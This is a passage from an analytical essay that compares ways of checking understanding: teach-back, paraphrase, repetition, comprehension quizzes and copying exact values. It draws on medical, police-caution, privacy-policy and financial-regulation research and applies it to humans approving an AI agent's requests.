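Later evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from the wider programmes that included teach-back. Rosa and colleagues describe a heart failure programme, run by staff from several professions, during which 30-day readmissions fell from 27.0% to 10.2%. Among bypass surgery patients, readmissions fell from 25.8% to 12.0% alongside a set of changes that included teach-back. Such programmes can include structured discharge plans and follow-up contacts, either of which could keep patients out of hospital.

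The results are weaker when teach-back is combined with fewer other interventions. In one heart failure study, patients who answered the teach-back questions correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to return within 30 days. In another, a nurse-led teach-back programme improved knowledge and self-care but didn't significantly reduce readmissions. A randomized trial found better self-care after a week but no significant difference in unplanned use of health services after a month. But one non-randomized study found both fewer readmissions and better self-care at three months.

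Readmission is a crude measure of whether teach-back worked, because patients with heart failure often return to hospital when their illness gets worse, however well they understood their instructions. The mixed results therefore don't show that understanding is unimportant.

### Why the trials cannot show how good a check it is

Talevski and colleagues found that teach-back was effective in 19 of 20 studies. This high rate probably reflects weaknesses in the research as much as the effectiveness of teach-back. They rated seven of the studies as weak, only nine were randomized trials, and some had no comparison group. Studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

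The results counted as "effective" vary widely. One Iranian study measured the happiness of women with breast cancer, and its teach-back group had between 8 and 11 education sessions of up to two hours each. A study of 23 patients with heart failure reported that readmissions fell from 18% to 13%, a difference of about one patient.

Teach-back trials are difficult to blind, because patients know whether a nurse has asked them to explain something. Patients who know they are in a study may pay more attention, and researchers who know which group a patient belongs to may score a vague answer more generously. Şenol and colleagues assessed 14 results from their nine trials and judged none to be at low risk of bias.

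The main problem, which better blinding would not solve, is that teach-back changes patients' understanding as well as measuring it. During teach-back, patients practise recalling the information, hear corrections and spend more time with the clinician. Any of these could raise a later test score, even if putting the information into their own words contributed nothing.

To find out what paraphrase adds, researchers would need to give two groups the same explanation, number of attempts and corrections, but have one group repeat the clinician's words and the other use their own. None of the trials described here did this. Most compared teach-back with ordinary care or education, and newer studies often still do. For example, *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* compares 105 patients who had teach-back after surgery on the aorta with 105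 who had routine nursing. A trial like this can show whether patients benefit from the intervention as a whole, but not whether paraphrase works better than repetition.

The trials also provide little evidence of how many misunderstandings teach-back misses. To measure this, a researcher would have to record who passed the check and then test those people independently, without teaching them anything in between. The Delft study came close to this without being designed to. The nurses were supposed to correct whatever patients got wrong, yet a few minutes later 29 of the 244 patients still had an incomplete understanding of at least one of the four topics. Some nurses may have stopped too early, or accepted answers that the researcher scored more strictly.

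The gains in these trials may depend heavily on correction, which an approver doesn't get from typing an explanation that nobody reads.

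## Does explaining in one's own words reveal errors that repeating hides?

A person who has misunderstood a message may still repeat it perfectly, but is likely to reveal the mistake when putting it into different words. This is the main argument for preferring paraphrase to repetition, and it is a good one, though the evidence is mixed. Studies of police suspects show that paraphrase uncovers misunderstandings that answering "yes" to "Do you understand?" conceals. But when researchers compared paraphrase with repetition directly, repetition sometimes exposed errors more clearly.

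### Why the two checks should find different errors

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) examines how people in conversation make sure they have understood each other. In one of its examples, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob could misunderstand this in several ways. The table adds what he might say if Ann asked him to repeat or paraphrase her words.

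| What Bob wrongly believes | If he repeats | If he paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ann said "She's sleeping" | "She's sleeping" (Ann notices) | "She's having a nap" (Ann notices) |
| Diane is leaving, not Connie | "She's leaving" (Ann doesn't notice) | "Diane's going" (Ann notices) |
| Connie is leaving her husband, not her job | "She's leaving" (Ann doesn't notice) | "Connie's marriage is over" (Ann notices) |

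Repetition exposes only the mishearing. Paraphrase can expose all three mistakes, but only if Bob spells out what he thinks Ann meant. If he just says "She's off", Ann still won't know which woman he has in mind.

Clark and Schaefer call a verbatim repetition a display, which shows what the listener heard, and a paraphrase a demonstration, which shows what the listener took it to mean. Surprisingly, they rank display as the stronger evidence of understanding, though they describe the ranking as rough. It suits messages whose exact form matters, such as an identification number, which a paraphrase could not confirm. In one of the British conversations they analyse, a speaker gives a book's number as "F six two" and the listener answers "F six two".

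The ranking looks wrong when people can hear a message correctly and still misinterpret it. In another of the conversations, someone asks "How much does Norman get off?", meaning time off work, and the listener eventually answers "only Friday and Monday". Clark and Schaefer point out that an answer of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have revealed a misunderstanding. Repeating the question would not have revealed it, because the listener would have said the same words whether thinking of days or pounds.

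In 1972, the educational psychologist Richard Anderson made a related argument about written tests. He argued that a correct answer doesn't show comprehension if the question reuses the wording of the text, because a reader can answer by matching words. For example, after reading the nonsense sentence "The dax mibbed the wug behind the florn", anyone can answer "What did the dax mib?" without knowing what the sentence means. Anderson proposed replacing the important words in the question with others that mean the same thing, so that only a reader who knew what "mibbed" meant could answer.

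*Measuring Reading Comprehension* describes a similar reading test. Schoolchildren read passages that were easy, suitable or hard for their reading level, then responded to four kinds of sentence: originals from the passage, paraphrases, sentences with a changed meaning, and distractors. A child who remembered only the wording would tend to reject the paraphrases and might well accept a sentence that looked like the original but meant something else.

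According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people store the exact wording of a message separately from its gist, the general meaning they drew from it. One memory can be right while the other is wrong. A patient may remember that the surgeon put the risk of a stroke at 2% without knowing whether that is high or low for such an operation. Another may forget the figure but know that the risk is serious enough to weigh against the benefits. A clinician who only asked them to repeat the figure would miss the first patient's lack of understanding and could wrongly conclude that the second patient hadn't understood the risk.

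Similarly, an approver who believed that a database snapshot was a small preview picture could retype the storage request without a mistake. If she had to explain it, she might write "it deletes old thumbnails". An engineer who read this would see the problem, but it would go unnoticed if nobody read her explanation.

Repeating a long sentence from memory depends partly on understanding it. Few people can remember such a sentence as mere sounds, so they partly rebuild it from what they understood. Researchers therefore often use sentence repetition to measure how well someone knows a second language. Cox and Davies (2012) found that scores on such a task correlated at 0.74 with scores on the listening section of a standard proficiency test. Someone copying a sentence from a screen does not need to rebuild it, because the words stay in view. Repetition from memory is therefore a more demanding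 check than copying, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### What experiments on note-taking show

Research on note-taking gives some support to the idea that people think harder about a message when they rephrase it. Bretzing and Kulhavy (1979) had high-school students take different kinds of notes while reading a passage. Some summarised it or paraphrased its main ideas, some copied the main ideas word for word, and others only searched the text for certain letters. The students who summarised or paraphrased did best on later questions, followed by those who copied and then those who searched for letters.

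*Individual Differences and Notetaking* cites this experiment in explaining that students learn from writing notes and can also study them afterwards. Students may learn little while copying, but they can still produce an excellent record.

Researchers have also examined the notes students choose to take. *The effects of note-taking strategies* describes work by Stefanou, Hoffman and Vielee (2008), who looked at how much of their notes students copied verbatim and how much they paraphrased or added themselves. Such comparisons are harder to interpret than experiments that tell students which kind of notes to take, because the students who rephrase a lecture may be those who already understand it best.

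The advantage of rephrasing has not always appeared in later experiments. In *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard* (2014), Mueller and Oppenheimer reported that students who took notes on laptops copied more of a lecture's wording than students who wrote by hand, and did worse on questions about its concepts. When Urry and colleagues (2021) repeated their first experiment, laptop users again copied more but didn't do worse on the test.

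All these experiments measure learning, whereas a check has to detect misunderstanding. To measure detection, a researcher would have to give the students' notes to a teacher and see whether the teacher could identify the students who had misunderstood. Paraphrased notes would probably reveal more misunderstandings than word-for-word notes, because a student who misunderstands a lecturer's definition of inflation can still copy it down correctly. But a paraphrase could help a student learn and still be too unclear for anyone else to judge.

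### What happens when police ask suspects to explain

Police cautions come closer to a real test of whether misunderstandings are detected, because an officer has to establish that a particular suspect has understood before the interview starts. Australian courts have wanted more than a "yes" for decades. The Australian Law Reform Commission quotes Justice Muirhead, who said that the traditional caution had proved inadequate for most Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory and that they often answered it with just the "monosyllabic 'yes'".

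In *R v Anunga* (1976), Justice Forster of the Northern Territory Supreme Court set out guidelines for questioning Aboriginal suspects. According to AustLII's *Criminal law*, a summary from an Australian legal database, an officer should explain the caution in simple terms, then ask the suspect to say what it means phrase by phrase, and should not start the interview until it is clear that the suspect understands. Like teach-back, this method checks understanding in small steps.

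Forster relied partly on his own observation and partly on evidence he had heard in numerous cases, according to the Law Reform Commission's *The Need for Special Protection of Aboriginal Suspects*. He had no experiment to draw on. Northern Territory police had put the guidelines into their own orders by 1979, according to the commission's *Safeguards for Aboriginal Suspects in Legislation and Police Standing Orders*.

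Writing the rule down did not solve the problem. Bowen (2021), in *Explaining the right to silence under Anunga*, reviews 40 years of the policy and notes that people have long recognised how hard the caution is to communicate. Eades (2018), in *Communicating the Right to Silence to Aboriginal Suspects*, examines a 2014 court decision from Western Australia. She argues that it shows the serious consequences when police don't follow the guidelines or don't understand how to. Like doctors with teach-back, police may not know how to carry out the check they are supposed to make.

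A group of linguists, psychologists and legal scholars published stricter guidelines in 2015. Under these guidelines, set out in the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Communicating Rights to Non-Native Speakers of English*, officers should ask suspects to explain each right, and the risks of giving it up, in their own words. If a suspect stays silent or only repeats the officer's words, the officer should stop the interview until a professional legal interpreter arrives.

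These guidelines treat word-for-word repetition as a warning sign. This is a sensible precaution, but they cite no research showing that people can repeat sentences as complex as these without understanding them.

### How many people can explain a caution

The English caution tells suspects that they don't have to speak, that keeping quiet about something they later rely on in court may harm their defence, and that what they say may be used as evidence. Clare, Gudjonsson and Harari (1998), in *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales)*, tested how well police officers, 72 students preparing for university and 15 members of the public could explain it. The officers struggled to explain their own caution.

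When participants could concentrate on one sentence at a time, six in ten of the students explained all three sentences correctly, well below the officers' result. Only one in ten of the participants from the public did, or one or two people. Like the officers, both groups found it harder when they heard the whole caution at once.

The authorities had introduced the 37-word caution after finding a 60-word draft too complex, but Clare and colleagues found that the shorter version was no easier to explain. The middle sentence probably causes much of the trouble, because it puts a condition about the interview and a possible consequence in court into a few words. Anyone who could remember those words could repeat them without working out how the condition and the consequence are related.

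Familiarity doesn't seem to help much either. In Fenner and colleagues' experiment, people who reported more experience of the criminal justice system understood the caution no better than other participants. They had presumably heard it more often and might have found it easier to recite, but the experiment didn't test this.

The British researchers did not ask the same people to repeat the caution, so their results can't show how many of the misunderstandings revealed by explaining it would also have appeared in repetition.

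DeClue's *Oral Miranda Warnings* describes a detective questioning a 17-year-old girl whom police suspected of murder. The detective had her rephrase each right as he read it, then cleared up what seemed to be misconceptions. In another case that DeClue reviewed, the record contained little useful information about whether the suspect had understood his rights. A court can later examine a suspect's explanation, even if the officer misjudged it at the time.

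### Separate scores for explaining and recognising

American police read suspects the Miranda warning, which tells them that they can stay silent, that what they say can be used in court, and that they can have a lawyer, free if they can't afford one. The psychologist Thomas Grisso developed tests of whether young people understand it. *Competence of Juveniles to Waive Rights* (Grisso, 1979) reports a project that tested young people in St. Louis, and also adults for comparison.

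In one of Grisso's tests, the person paraphrases each part of the warning. In another, the recognition test, the person judges whether other sentences mean the same as the warning, and so barely has to speak. In a third, the person answers questions about how the rights work in practice, including what happens in an interrogation and what a lawyer is for.

The recognition test only requires people to recognise the right meaning, so poor explaining can't account for their mistakes. This helps to answer the objection that people who paraphrase badly might understand but be bad at explaining. When 958 students at two American universities took the test, they struggled most with the right to a court-appointed lawyer. They also found the right to silence significantly harder than the warning that a court might hear what they said.

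People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the other. In *Factor structure of the Miranda Rights Comprehension Instruments-II*, Zelle gave an updated version of Grisso's tests to 183 adolescents in juvenile facilities in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts. In the statistical analysis, the paraphrase and recognition scores grouped together, while the questions about how the rights work formed a separate group. The separation is uncertain, because a model that treated all the tests as measuring one ability also fitted the data well. If the separation is real, someone could explain the words of a right correctly and still not know how to use it.

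### Correct explanations that hide a misunderstanding

People can paraphrase "You do not have to say anything" without grasping what it means for them. A suspect who correctly rewords it as "I don't need to talk" may still believe that the officer will hold him longer if he stays silent, or that the rule stops applying once the officer asks a direct question. An accurate paraphrase may not reveal these mistakes because the original sentence doesn't address either point. The 2015 guidelines partly address this problem by having suspects explain both the right and the risks of giving it up.

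Suspects can also repeat someone else's paraphrase. Heini, in *‘Basically, I’m gonna ask you a load of questions’*, analysed interviews with 17- and 18-year-old suspects from two English police forces and found that interviewers tended to explain the caution. This helps confused suspects. But if the officer says "that means you can keep quiet if you want" and then asks for an explanation, the suspect can answer "I can keep quiet if I want". That answer differs from the official caution and would count as the suspect's own words, but it repeats what the officer just said. A fair check would have to compare the answer with everything the suspect had heard.

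Sometimes the person judging the explanation is mistaken too. In *An analysis of how the police ‘caution’ is presented to juvenile suspects*, both suspects and officers revealed misconceptions when they explained the caution. An officer who misunderstands part of the caution may accept a wrong paraphrase because it matches his own understanding, or correct a suspect who was right. Repetition avoids this problem because anyone with the text can check whether the words match.

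### Poor explanations from people who understand

To paraphrase a message, a person has to understand the original words and find new ones. Finding new words is harder for people who understand a language better than they speak it, as many do in a second language. Anyone paraphrasing also has to remember the message while rewording it, as the police officers did when they heard the whole caution.

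People also leave out points that seem too obvious to mention, as some of the Queensland students probably did with the right to silence. When a point is missing, the examiner can't tell from the answer alone whether the person forgot it, misunderstood it or left it out on purpose.

A follow-up question can often clarify whether someone has understood. Examiners who use the updated Grisso tests ask for clarification when an answer is incomplete or ambiguous. In *The MRCI with juvenile detainees*, researchers rescored the answers of 231 young people who had been in trouble with the law, counting only what they had said before being asked to clarify. For most of them the score changed little, but 15.7% of the percentile scores on the paraphrase test fell sharply.

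These young people would have seemed to understand much less if only their first answers had counted. Some presumably knew more than they first said. Others may have picked up a hint from the examiner's question or worked out the answer while talking. A typed box that accepts one explanation without follow-up would miss these later answers and would probably fail some people who understood.

How much such failures matter depends on the response to them. Under the 2015 guidelines, a suspect who explains badly gets an interpreter. This takes time, but it is reasonable whether the suspect didn't understand or couldn't find the English words. Simply not letting the person continue would be much less fair to people working in a second language.

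### Do any studies compare repetition and paraphrase directly?

A few do, mostly with people learning English, and they don't clearly favour paraphrase.

Frizelle, O'Neill and Bishop (2017) had 33 English-speaking children repeat sentences and also choose the picture that matched each one, and concluded that children sometimes repeat a sentence without understanding it. But choosing between several similar pictures is demanding, so some children may have understood the sentence and still picked the wrong picture. The experiment also didn't include paraphrase; it compared repetition only with a kind of comprehension question.

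Pavlenko, Hepford and Jarvis (2019) came closer, using the Miranda warning. They had 59 people who spoke English as a second language and 41 native speakers listen to it one sentence at a time and write down the meaning in their own words. Fewer than 3% of the second-language speakers reached the level the researchers set for understanding. To check whether paraphrasing had made the task too hard, the researchers had another 12 second-language speakers write the sentences down as dictation. The two groups' scores followed a similar pattern, and the researchers concluded that the paraphrase task had not underestimated understanding.

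Twelve people are too few to settle the question. Dictation also requires people to write in English, so both tasks could have underestimated what the participants understood. In each group, some participants repeated the words exactly and others paraphrased. The researchers scored both the same way, so the results can't show which kind of answer was better evidence of understanding.

The most direct comparison comes from Akbary, Benzaia, Jarvis and Park (2023). They had 49 people, 41 of them second-language speakers, repeat 30 ordinary sentences aloud word for word and also restate the same sentences aloud in their own words. Scores on the two tasks were very strongly correlated (0.94) when the researchers scored each task by its own rules.

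This is partly because people who tried to repeat a sentence exactly often ended up paraphrasing it, so the two tasks produced similar answers. The correlation also covers people ranging from those who know little English to native speakers. People who know more English will do better on both tasks, even if the tasks reveal different mistakes in particular sentences.

Where the answers differed, repetition revealed errors more clearly. People were more likely to leave out an important part of the meaning when they paraphrased. One participant restated "Before he can go outside, he has to finish cleaning his room" as "He has to finish this room". The participant may have missed the point about going outside or just thought it unnecessary. Repetition more often produced mistakes with only one plausible explanation, such as saying "line" instead of "light".

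Benzaia and colleagues (2024) then had 41 people repeat the Miranda warning aloud instead of paraphrasing it. The native speakers' scores had nearly the same distribution as in the earlier paraphrase study, and the researchers arrived at almost the same threshold for understanding, 14 points out of 22 instead of 15. Repetition therefore seems to be a workable measure of how well someone understands a spoken warning in a second language.

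These results weaken the claim that only an explanation in one's own words can show understanding. They don't extend to copying, because the participants heard each sentence and had to reproduce it from memory. They could mishear a word, and they needed some grasp of the sentence to rebuild it. An approver who retypes a request from the screen can't mishear it and doesn't need to rebuild it from memory, so most of the mistakes that made repetition informative in these experiments would not arise.

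None of these experiments compares the misunderstandings people reveal when they copy a visible message with those they reveal when they paraphrase it. For text on a screen, the case for paraphrase still rests mainly on the argument that people can copy words without thinking about their meaning. That argument is strong when the concern is whether someone has misunderstood what a message means, provided that a competent person reads the explanation and can ask about anything missing.

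## What do comprehension questions catch, and what do they let through?

Someone competent has to judge a paraphrase, whereas a computer can mark the answers to comprehension questions once the questioner has decided which points matter. This makes questions attractive for websites and apps, where nobody is there to listen. How much misunderstanding the questions catch depends heavily on how the questioner writes them and on what happens to people who get them wrong.

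### Facts, restatements and inferences

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested parents on the privacy policy of KidsZone, a learning app for children. The policy sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and says that "The arbitrator's decision shall be final and binding." The table gives three kinds of question about this clause. The restated version comes from the experiment, and the others are hypothetical.

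| Kind of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | Whose decision is final and binding? | The arbitrator's |
| Restated fact | How is a dispute about the privacy policy resolved? | Someone outside the courts makes a binding decision |
| Inference | If KidsZone leaked your child's address, could you ask a judge to award you damages? | Probably not |

A parent could answer the stated-fact question by matching words, which is the weakness Anderson identified. The restated question avoids the word "arbitrator", so the parent has to know what arbitration means. The inference question requires the parent to apply the clause to a situation the policy never mentions, as consequence questions usually do.

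Only 32.4% of parents answered the restated question correctly at the first attempt, the lowest score in the quiz. The question had four possible answers, so guessing would have produced about 25%. But people can also fail an easy question because they haven't read the text. The policy's opening lines say that the law requires a parent's consent for children under 13. When the quiz asked about this in similar words, only 42.0% got it right.

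Parents chose from a list of answers, so they only had to recognise the right one. This suits people who understand more than they can express, as Grisso's recognition test did with the Miranda warning. An open question can reveal mistakes that the questioner didn't foresee. A parent who thinks an arbitrator only gives advice would probably say so in a typed answer, but might pick the right option from a list because the alternatives, such as a vote by the app's moderators, look worse. However, somebody has to mark typed answers, and like paraphrases, they can underestimate how much people who write badly understand.

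### When a question gives its answer away

A parent could summarise the policy fairly without mentioning arbitration, and a question about disputes would show whether she knew about it. But a question can also give away the information it is meant to check. One quiz question was what KidsZone does before collecting location data that could reveal a child's street address. Anyone reading it learns that the app may collect such data, which they might have missed in the policy. The right answer was that KidsZone seeks "verifiable parental consent". Another question was when the law requires "verifiable parental consent", so a parent who had read none of the policy could have worked out the answer.

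This is a fault in a test of understanding, but it can be useful when the aim is to prevent a mistake. In the storage example, the question about the customer's January data alerted the approver to a possible problem.

The answer options can contain clues too. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, reviewed the knowledge tests that cryptocurrency firms give new customers. According to the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), some tests offered clearly implausible alternatives. In others, "all of the above" was correct every time it appeared, or the correct answer was always much longer than the rest. A customer who noticed these patterns could do well without knowing anything about cryptocurrency. The FCA's examples of good practice include giving every question at least three plausible answers.

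Some firms also asked customers to rate their own knowledge and gave them points for high ratings. These questions have the same weakness as "Do you understand?", and they also bring confident customers closer to passing.

### How 293 parents did on a privacy quiz

Ma and colleagues recruited US parents with a child aged three to eight and asked them to imagine that the child wanted to use KidsZone. Everyone had to scroll through the same policy of more than a thousand words, then take a six-question quiz without looking back. The researchers set the pass threshold at 80%, so five correct answers counted as a pass.

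The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of six designs. Some designs highlighted the key terms or added short explanations in plain language. Others split the policy into six sections and kept parents on each for at least five seconds. In the slide recap, parents saw the plain policy and then seven illustrated slides about its key terms, again with a five-second minimum.

In three designs, parents had to pass the quiz before they could consent. Those who failed learned which answers were wrong, but not the correct answers, then reviewed the material and took the same quiz again. Anyone who failed twice could not consent. In the other three designs, parents took the quiz once, saw the correct answers and could consent whatever their score.

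| Design | Passed first time | Passed on retake | Median time on policy, first attempt | Felt the time was a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% (8 of 46) | No retake | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Highlighting | 19.1% (9 of 47) | No retake | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlighting in timed sections | 30.6% (15 of 49) | No retake | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
| Highlighting and explanations | 20.8% (10 of 48) | 18.4% (7 of 38) | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
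| Highlighting and explanations in timed sections | 14.5% (8 of 55) | 34.0% (16 of 47) | 51 seconds | 43.6% |
| Plain text and slide recap | 41.7% (20 of 48) | 21.4% (6 of 28) | 70 seconds | 31.2% |

Half of the plain-text group spent ten seconds or less on the policy, far too little time to read it. The group's low pass rate therefore reflects how people treat privacy policies more than how hard this one was to understand.

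The pass rate with the slide recap was more than twice the rate with plain text, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Six designs make 15 pairs to compare, so some large gaps are likely to appear by chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the only reliable difference was between the slide recap and the timed sections with explanations. Average scores ranged only from 52% to 63% and did not differ reliably.

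The recap may still have helped, because the researchers chose the sample size for comparing average scores across all six groups, not pass rates between two of them. If it did help, the reason would be unclear. Parents in that group saw the key terms twice, and each slide showed a question about one term followed by the answer, which must have prepared them well for the quiz.

On the retake, 75 of 113 parents (66.4%) improved their score, typically by about one question, but only 29 passed. Some of the improvement may have come from eliminating wrong answers. Of the parents who first got the arbitration question wrong, 31.5% got it right the second time. About 33% would have done so by ruling out their first choice and guessing among the remaining three, so rereading seems to have taught few of them what arbitration means.

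Overall, retakers corrected between 45% and 52% of their wrong answers, depending on the design. That is more than elimination would explain, so they probably learned something about the other topics. But they also missed at least a fifth of the questions they had first answered correctly, which suggests that many of those first answers were guesses.

Parents who had explanations in timed sections did best on the retake. They spent a median of 80 seconds on the policy the second time, compared with 8.5 seconds for those who had explanations without timed sections. They may also have had an advantage because so few of them had passed at first that more capable people were left to retake it.

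Parents typically spent only about two minutes on the plain policy and its quiz, two and a half minutes on the version with slides, and between one and two and a half minutes on a retake. Yet more than 40% found the process a burden in each of the two designs that combined explanations with a retake. The true figure could be higher, because 914 of the 1,207 people who began the study didn't finish it. Most left near the start, but some may have left because the checks annoyed them.

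### Failing the quiz did not stop parents agreeing

When parents could consent without passing the quiz, 107 of the 110 who failed it (97.3%) still consented, compared with 31 of the 32 who passed (96.9%). The quiz detected a great deal of misunderstanding but did not stop parents who failed it from consenting.

The experiment can't show that these parents made a bad decision because they didn't understand the policy. They saw the correct answers before they consented, so some may have understood the terms by then. Nearly all the parents who passed also agreed to the terms, so those who failed might well have agreed even with full understanding. The decision was also imaginary, and the app collected none of the personal data the policy described.

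The result does show that agreement is very weak evidence of understanding. Parents' own judgments of their understanding weren't much better. Across all six designs, 85.4% said they understood the app's privacy terms, but only 70 of the 293 (23.9%) had passed the quiz on the first attempt.

In the designs that required parents to pass the quiz before consenting, 84 of 151 parents never passed and so could not consent. The other designs suggest that almost all of them would otherwise have agreed. Blocking them was useful only if they would have objected to something they had misunderstood. Testing this would require decisions with a known right answer, like the approval requests that Hossain and colleagues used.

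### What a pass mark lets through

A comprehension test also lets through some people who don't understand. Suppose a test has six questions and a pass mark of five, and someone has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. The chance of six correct answers is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The chance of exactly five is 6 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4, or 18.7%, because the wrong answer could be to any of the six questions. This person therefore has a 23% chance of passing.

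Someone with a 23% chance of passing a quiz might fail and then take a fresh one with the same chance of passing. The chance of failing both is 0.77 × 0.77, or about 59%, so they have a 41% chance of passing at least once, even if they learn nothing between attempts.

People in real groups differ in how much they know. Parents who saw the slide recap averaged 60% on the first quiz, and 41.7% of them passed, compared with the 23% expected if every parent had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Some evidently knew most of the answers while others knew few.

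Retakes also help people who understand but make a slip. Someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly has an 89% chance of passing the first time and a 99% chance of passing within two attempts. Requiring all six answers to be correct would cut the weaker candidate's chance on a single attempt to 5%, but also the stronger candidate's to 53%. With only six questions, any pass mark will let through some people who know too little or stop some who know enough.

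Someone who knows nothing has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer to a question with four options, and a 50% chance if the question is yes or no. This is one reason the FCA's guidance discourages yes-or-no questions. Guessing rarely gets anyone through a longer test at the first attempt, but it becomes very effective if the questions stay the same and the person finds out which answers were wrong. The table shows the chance that a guesser has scored at least five out of six by each attempt, with four options per question.

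| Candidate | After 1 attempt | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 60% chance on each question, gets new questions each time | 23% | 41% | 55% | 65% |
| Guesses, gets new questions each time | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Guesses, gets the same questions and knows which answers were wrong | 0.5% | 11% | 53% | 100% |

A guesser who keeps the right answers and eliminates the wrong ones is certain to pass by the fourth attempt, because each question then has only one option left. Ma and colleagues reused their questions and told parents which answers were wrong, but they allowed only two attempts, so a parent who knew nothing would probably still have failed.

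Another problem is that a pass mark treats every question as equally important. A parent who knew everything except what arbitration meant would always score five out of six and pass. The FCA found that most of the cryptocurrency firms it reviewed let customers pass with one or more wrong answers, even if a mistake showed that they fundamentally misunderstood a risk. Its examples of good practice include "key" questions that customers must answer correctly whatever their total score. It also suggests telling customers who pass which topics they got wrong, because they could otherwise take the pass as confirming a mistaken belief.

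### Investors who retry until they pass

In the UK, people who want to buy certain high-risk investments, such as peer-to-peer loans, must first go through an "appropriateness assessment". The firm checks whether they have the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, usually with an online quiz. Based on the arithmetic, customers could probably pass many of these quizzes by retaking them repeatedly, and there are signs that some did.

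The FCA's *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high risk investments, including cryptoassets*, a January 2022 consultation paper, reports findings from peer-to-peer lending and crowdfunding platforms. Of the firms that responded, 41% put no limit on how often or how quickly customers could retake the assessment. Only 2% asked different questions the next time, and many told customers exactly which answers had caused them to fail. The FCA had seen message boards where customers discussed taking a test more than 20 times until they passed. The tests clearly made this possible, though the posts can't show how common it was.

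Some firms made passing even easier by printing hints above the questions or warning customers before they submitted a wrong answer. Some crowdfunding tests covered only terminology, such as the definition of an equity investment, so a customer could pass without realising that they might lose all their money. The rules at the time also let a firm accept a customer who had failed, as long as it gave a warning.

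In its experiments, the FCA also had people tick a box to confirm they understood that they could lose all their money. This did not improve their understanding beyond what clear risk information had already achieved, and it made them less likely to open the detailed warning.

In August 2022 the FCA published stricter rules, which it later extended to cryptocurrency. A firm must now judge the investment appropriate before it processes the customer's order, and must ask different questions at each attempt. A customer can try again immediately after failing once, but has to wait at least 24 hours after each later failure. The cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com describes the same arrangement on its help page, *Appropriateness Assessment*.

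The new questions stop customers from finding the answers by elimination, but the wait only slows down a persistent customer. Someone with a 60% chance of answering each of six questions correctly could make nine attempts within a week, and would have a 91% chance of passing at least once without learning anything. The FCA hopes that customers will use the wait to do research. Some cryptocurrency firms go further and permanently lock out customers who keep failing.

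Changing the questions can also leave some risks untested. The FCA's 2024 review found that some firms drew questions at random from a single pool, so a test might include several questions about one risk and none about another. Firms with better tests drew one question from each topic.

Some firms objected to the stricter rules, saying that many investors fail at first because they are overconfident or skim the test in irritation, and that people learn best when they find out exactly what they got wrong. The second objection is strong, since patients in the Finnish surgery trial who discussed their corrected tests with a nurse still knew more six months later. The FCA wanted the assessment to measure what customers already knew, while many firms were using it to teach them.

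A firm can correct a customer's misunderstanding and still test comprehension by asking a new question about the same point. Repeating the same question might only show that the customer remembers the correction. The final rules allow roughly this approach, because firms may explain a customer's misconceptions but should not just point out which questions the customer got wrong.

A firm that makes money when its customers pass may not want a strict test. The FCA describes a company selling mini-bonds (loans from members of the public to a business) that phoned a customer after her assessment found the investment inappropriate for her. The company told her to fill in the form again in a way that would get her application accepted. She invested and lost £80,000 when the company went into administration. The FCA now advises firms not to encourage customers to retake an assessment they have failed.

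## When is copying the exact words the better check?

Copying the exact words is the better check when the likely error is in a digit, a name, a dose or an address. A program can compare the copy with the original character by character, so nobody has to write good comprehension questions.

Suppose an agent asks for permission to pay a supplier's March invoice into account 20394417, but the supplier's real account is 20394471. An approver who has to paraphrase the request might write "pays the supplier's March bill", which fits either account. Writing out the number at least makes her look at the digits. Pilots read altitudes back to air traffic controllers for a similar reason, and the controller can catch a mistake because he knows which altitude he gave. The approver may have nobody who knows the correct account number to check hers. If she copies the number from the request, the program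 will compare her copy with the same wrong number and find a match.

### Copying from the request or from another source

The approver can improve the check by entering the account number from another source, such as the contract the supplier signed, so that the program compares two separately obtained numbers.

| What the approver does | What she enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retypes the number shown in the request | 20394417 | The numbers match and the payment goes ahead |
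| Enters the number from the supplier's contract | 20394471 | The numbers differ and the payment stops |
| Enters the number from a forged invoice, which the agent also used | 20394417 | The numbers match and the payment goes ahead |

When the approver retypes the account number from the request, she will catch a wrong one only if she remembers the right account or finds the number odd enough to look up. When she enters the number from the contract, she doesn't have to notice an error herself, because the program compares her entry with the request. But the forged invoice shows that a second document helps only if it doesn't contain the same mistake as the first.

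Independent entry will sometimes stop a correct payment because the approver mistypes the account number. If she mistypes 1% of digits, she will get at least one wrong in about 7.7% of eight-digit numbers (1 − 0.99⁸). A slip is much less likely to let the wrong payment through, because she would have to turn the right number into exactly the wrong one, which here means mistyping two particular digits as two other particular digits. If slips were independent and every wrong digit equally likely, the chance would be about one in a million. The true figure is higher, because people often swap neighbouring digits and these two account numbers differ only by such a swap, but it should still be small.

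If the approver can see the number in the request when she tries again after a mismatch, she may assume the mistake was hers and copy the number from the request.

In the storage example, the approver could enter the store and the cut-off from the instructions her company gave the agent. This would catch a request that named the wrong store or said 9 days instead of 90, even if she was barely paying attention. It would not save the customer's January records, because that request had the right store and cut-off.

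People face a similar choice when they connect two wireless devices. Oxford University Computing Laboratory's *Usability and Security of Out-Of-Band Channels in Secure Device Pairing Protocols* (2009), the announcement of a research talk, gives mobile payments as an example of where this matters. An attacker might get between the two devices, so each one displays a short code, and the codes should match. In "compare and confirm", the user looks at both screens and says whether they do. In "copy and enter", the user types the code from one device into the other, which compares the two codes.

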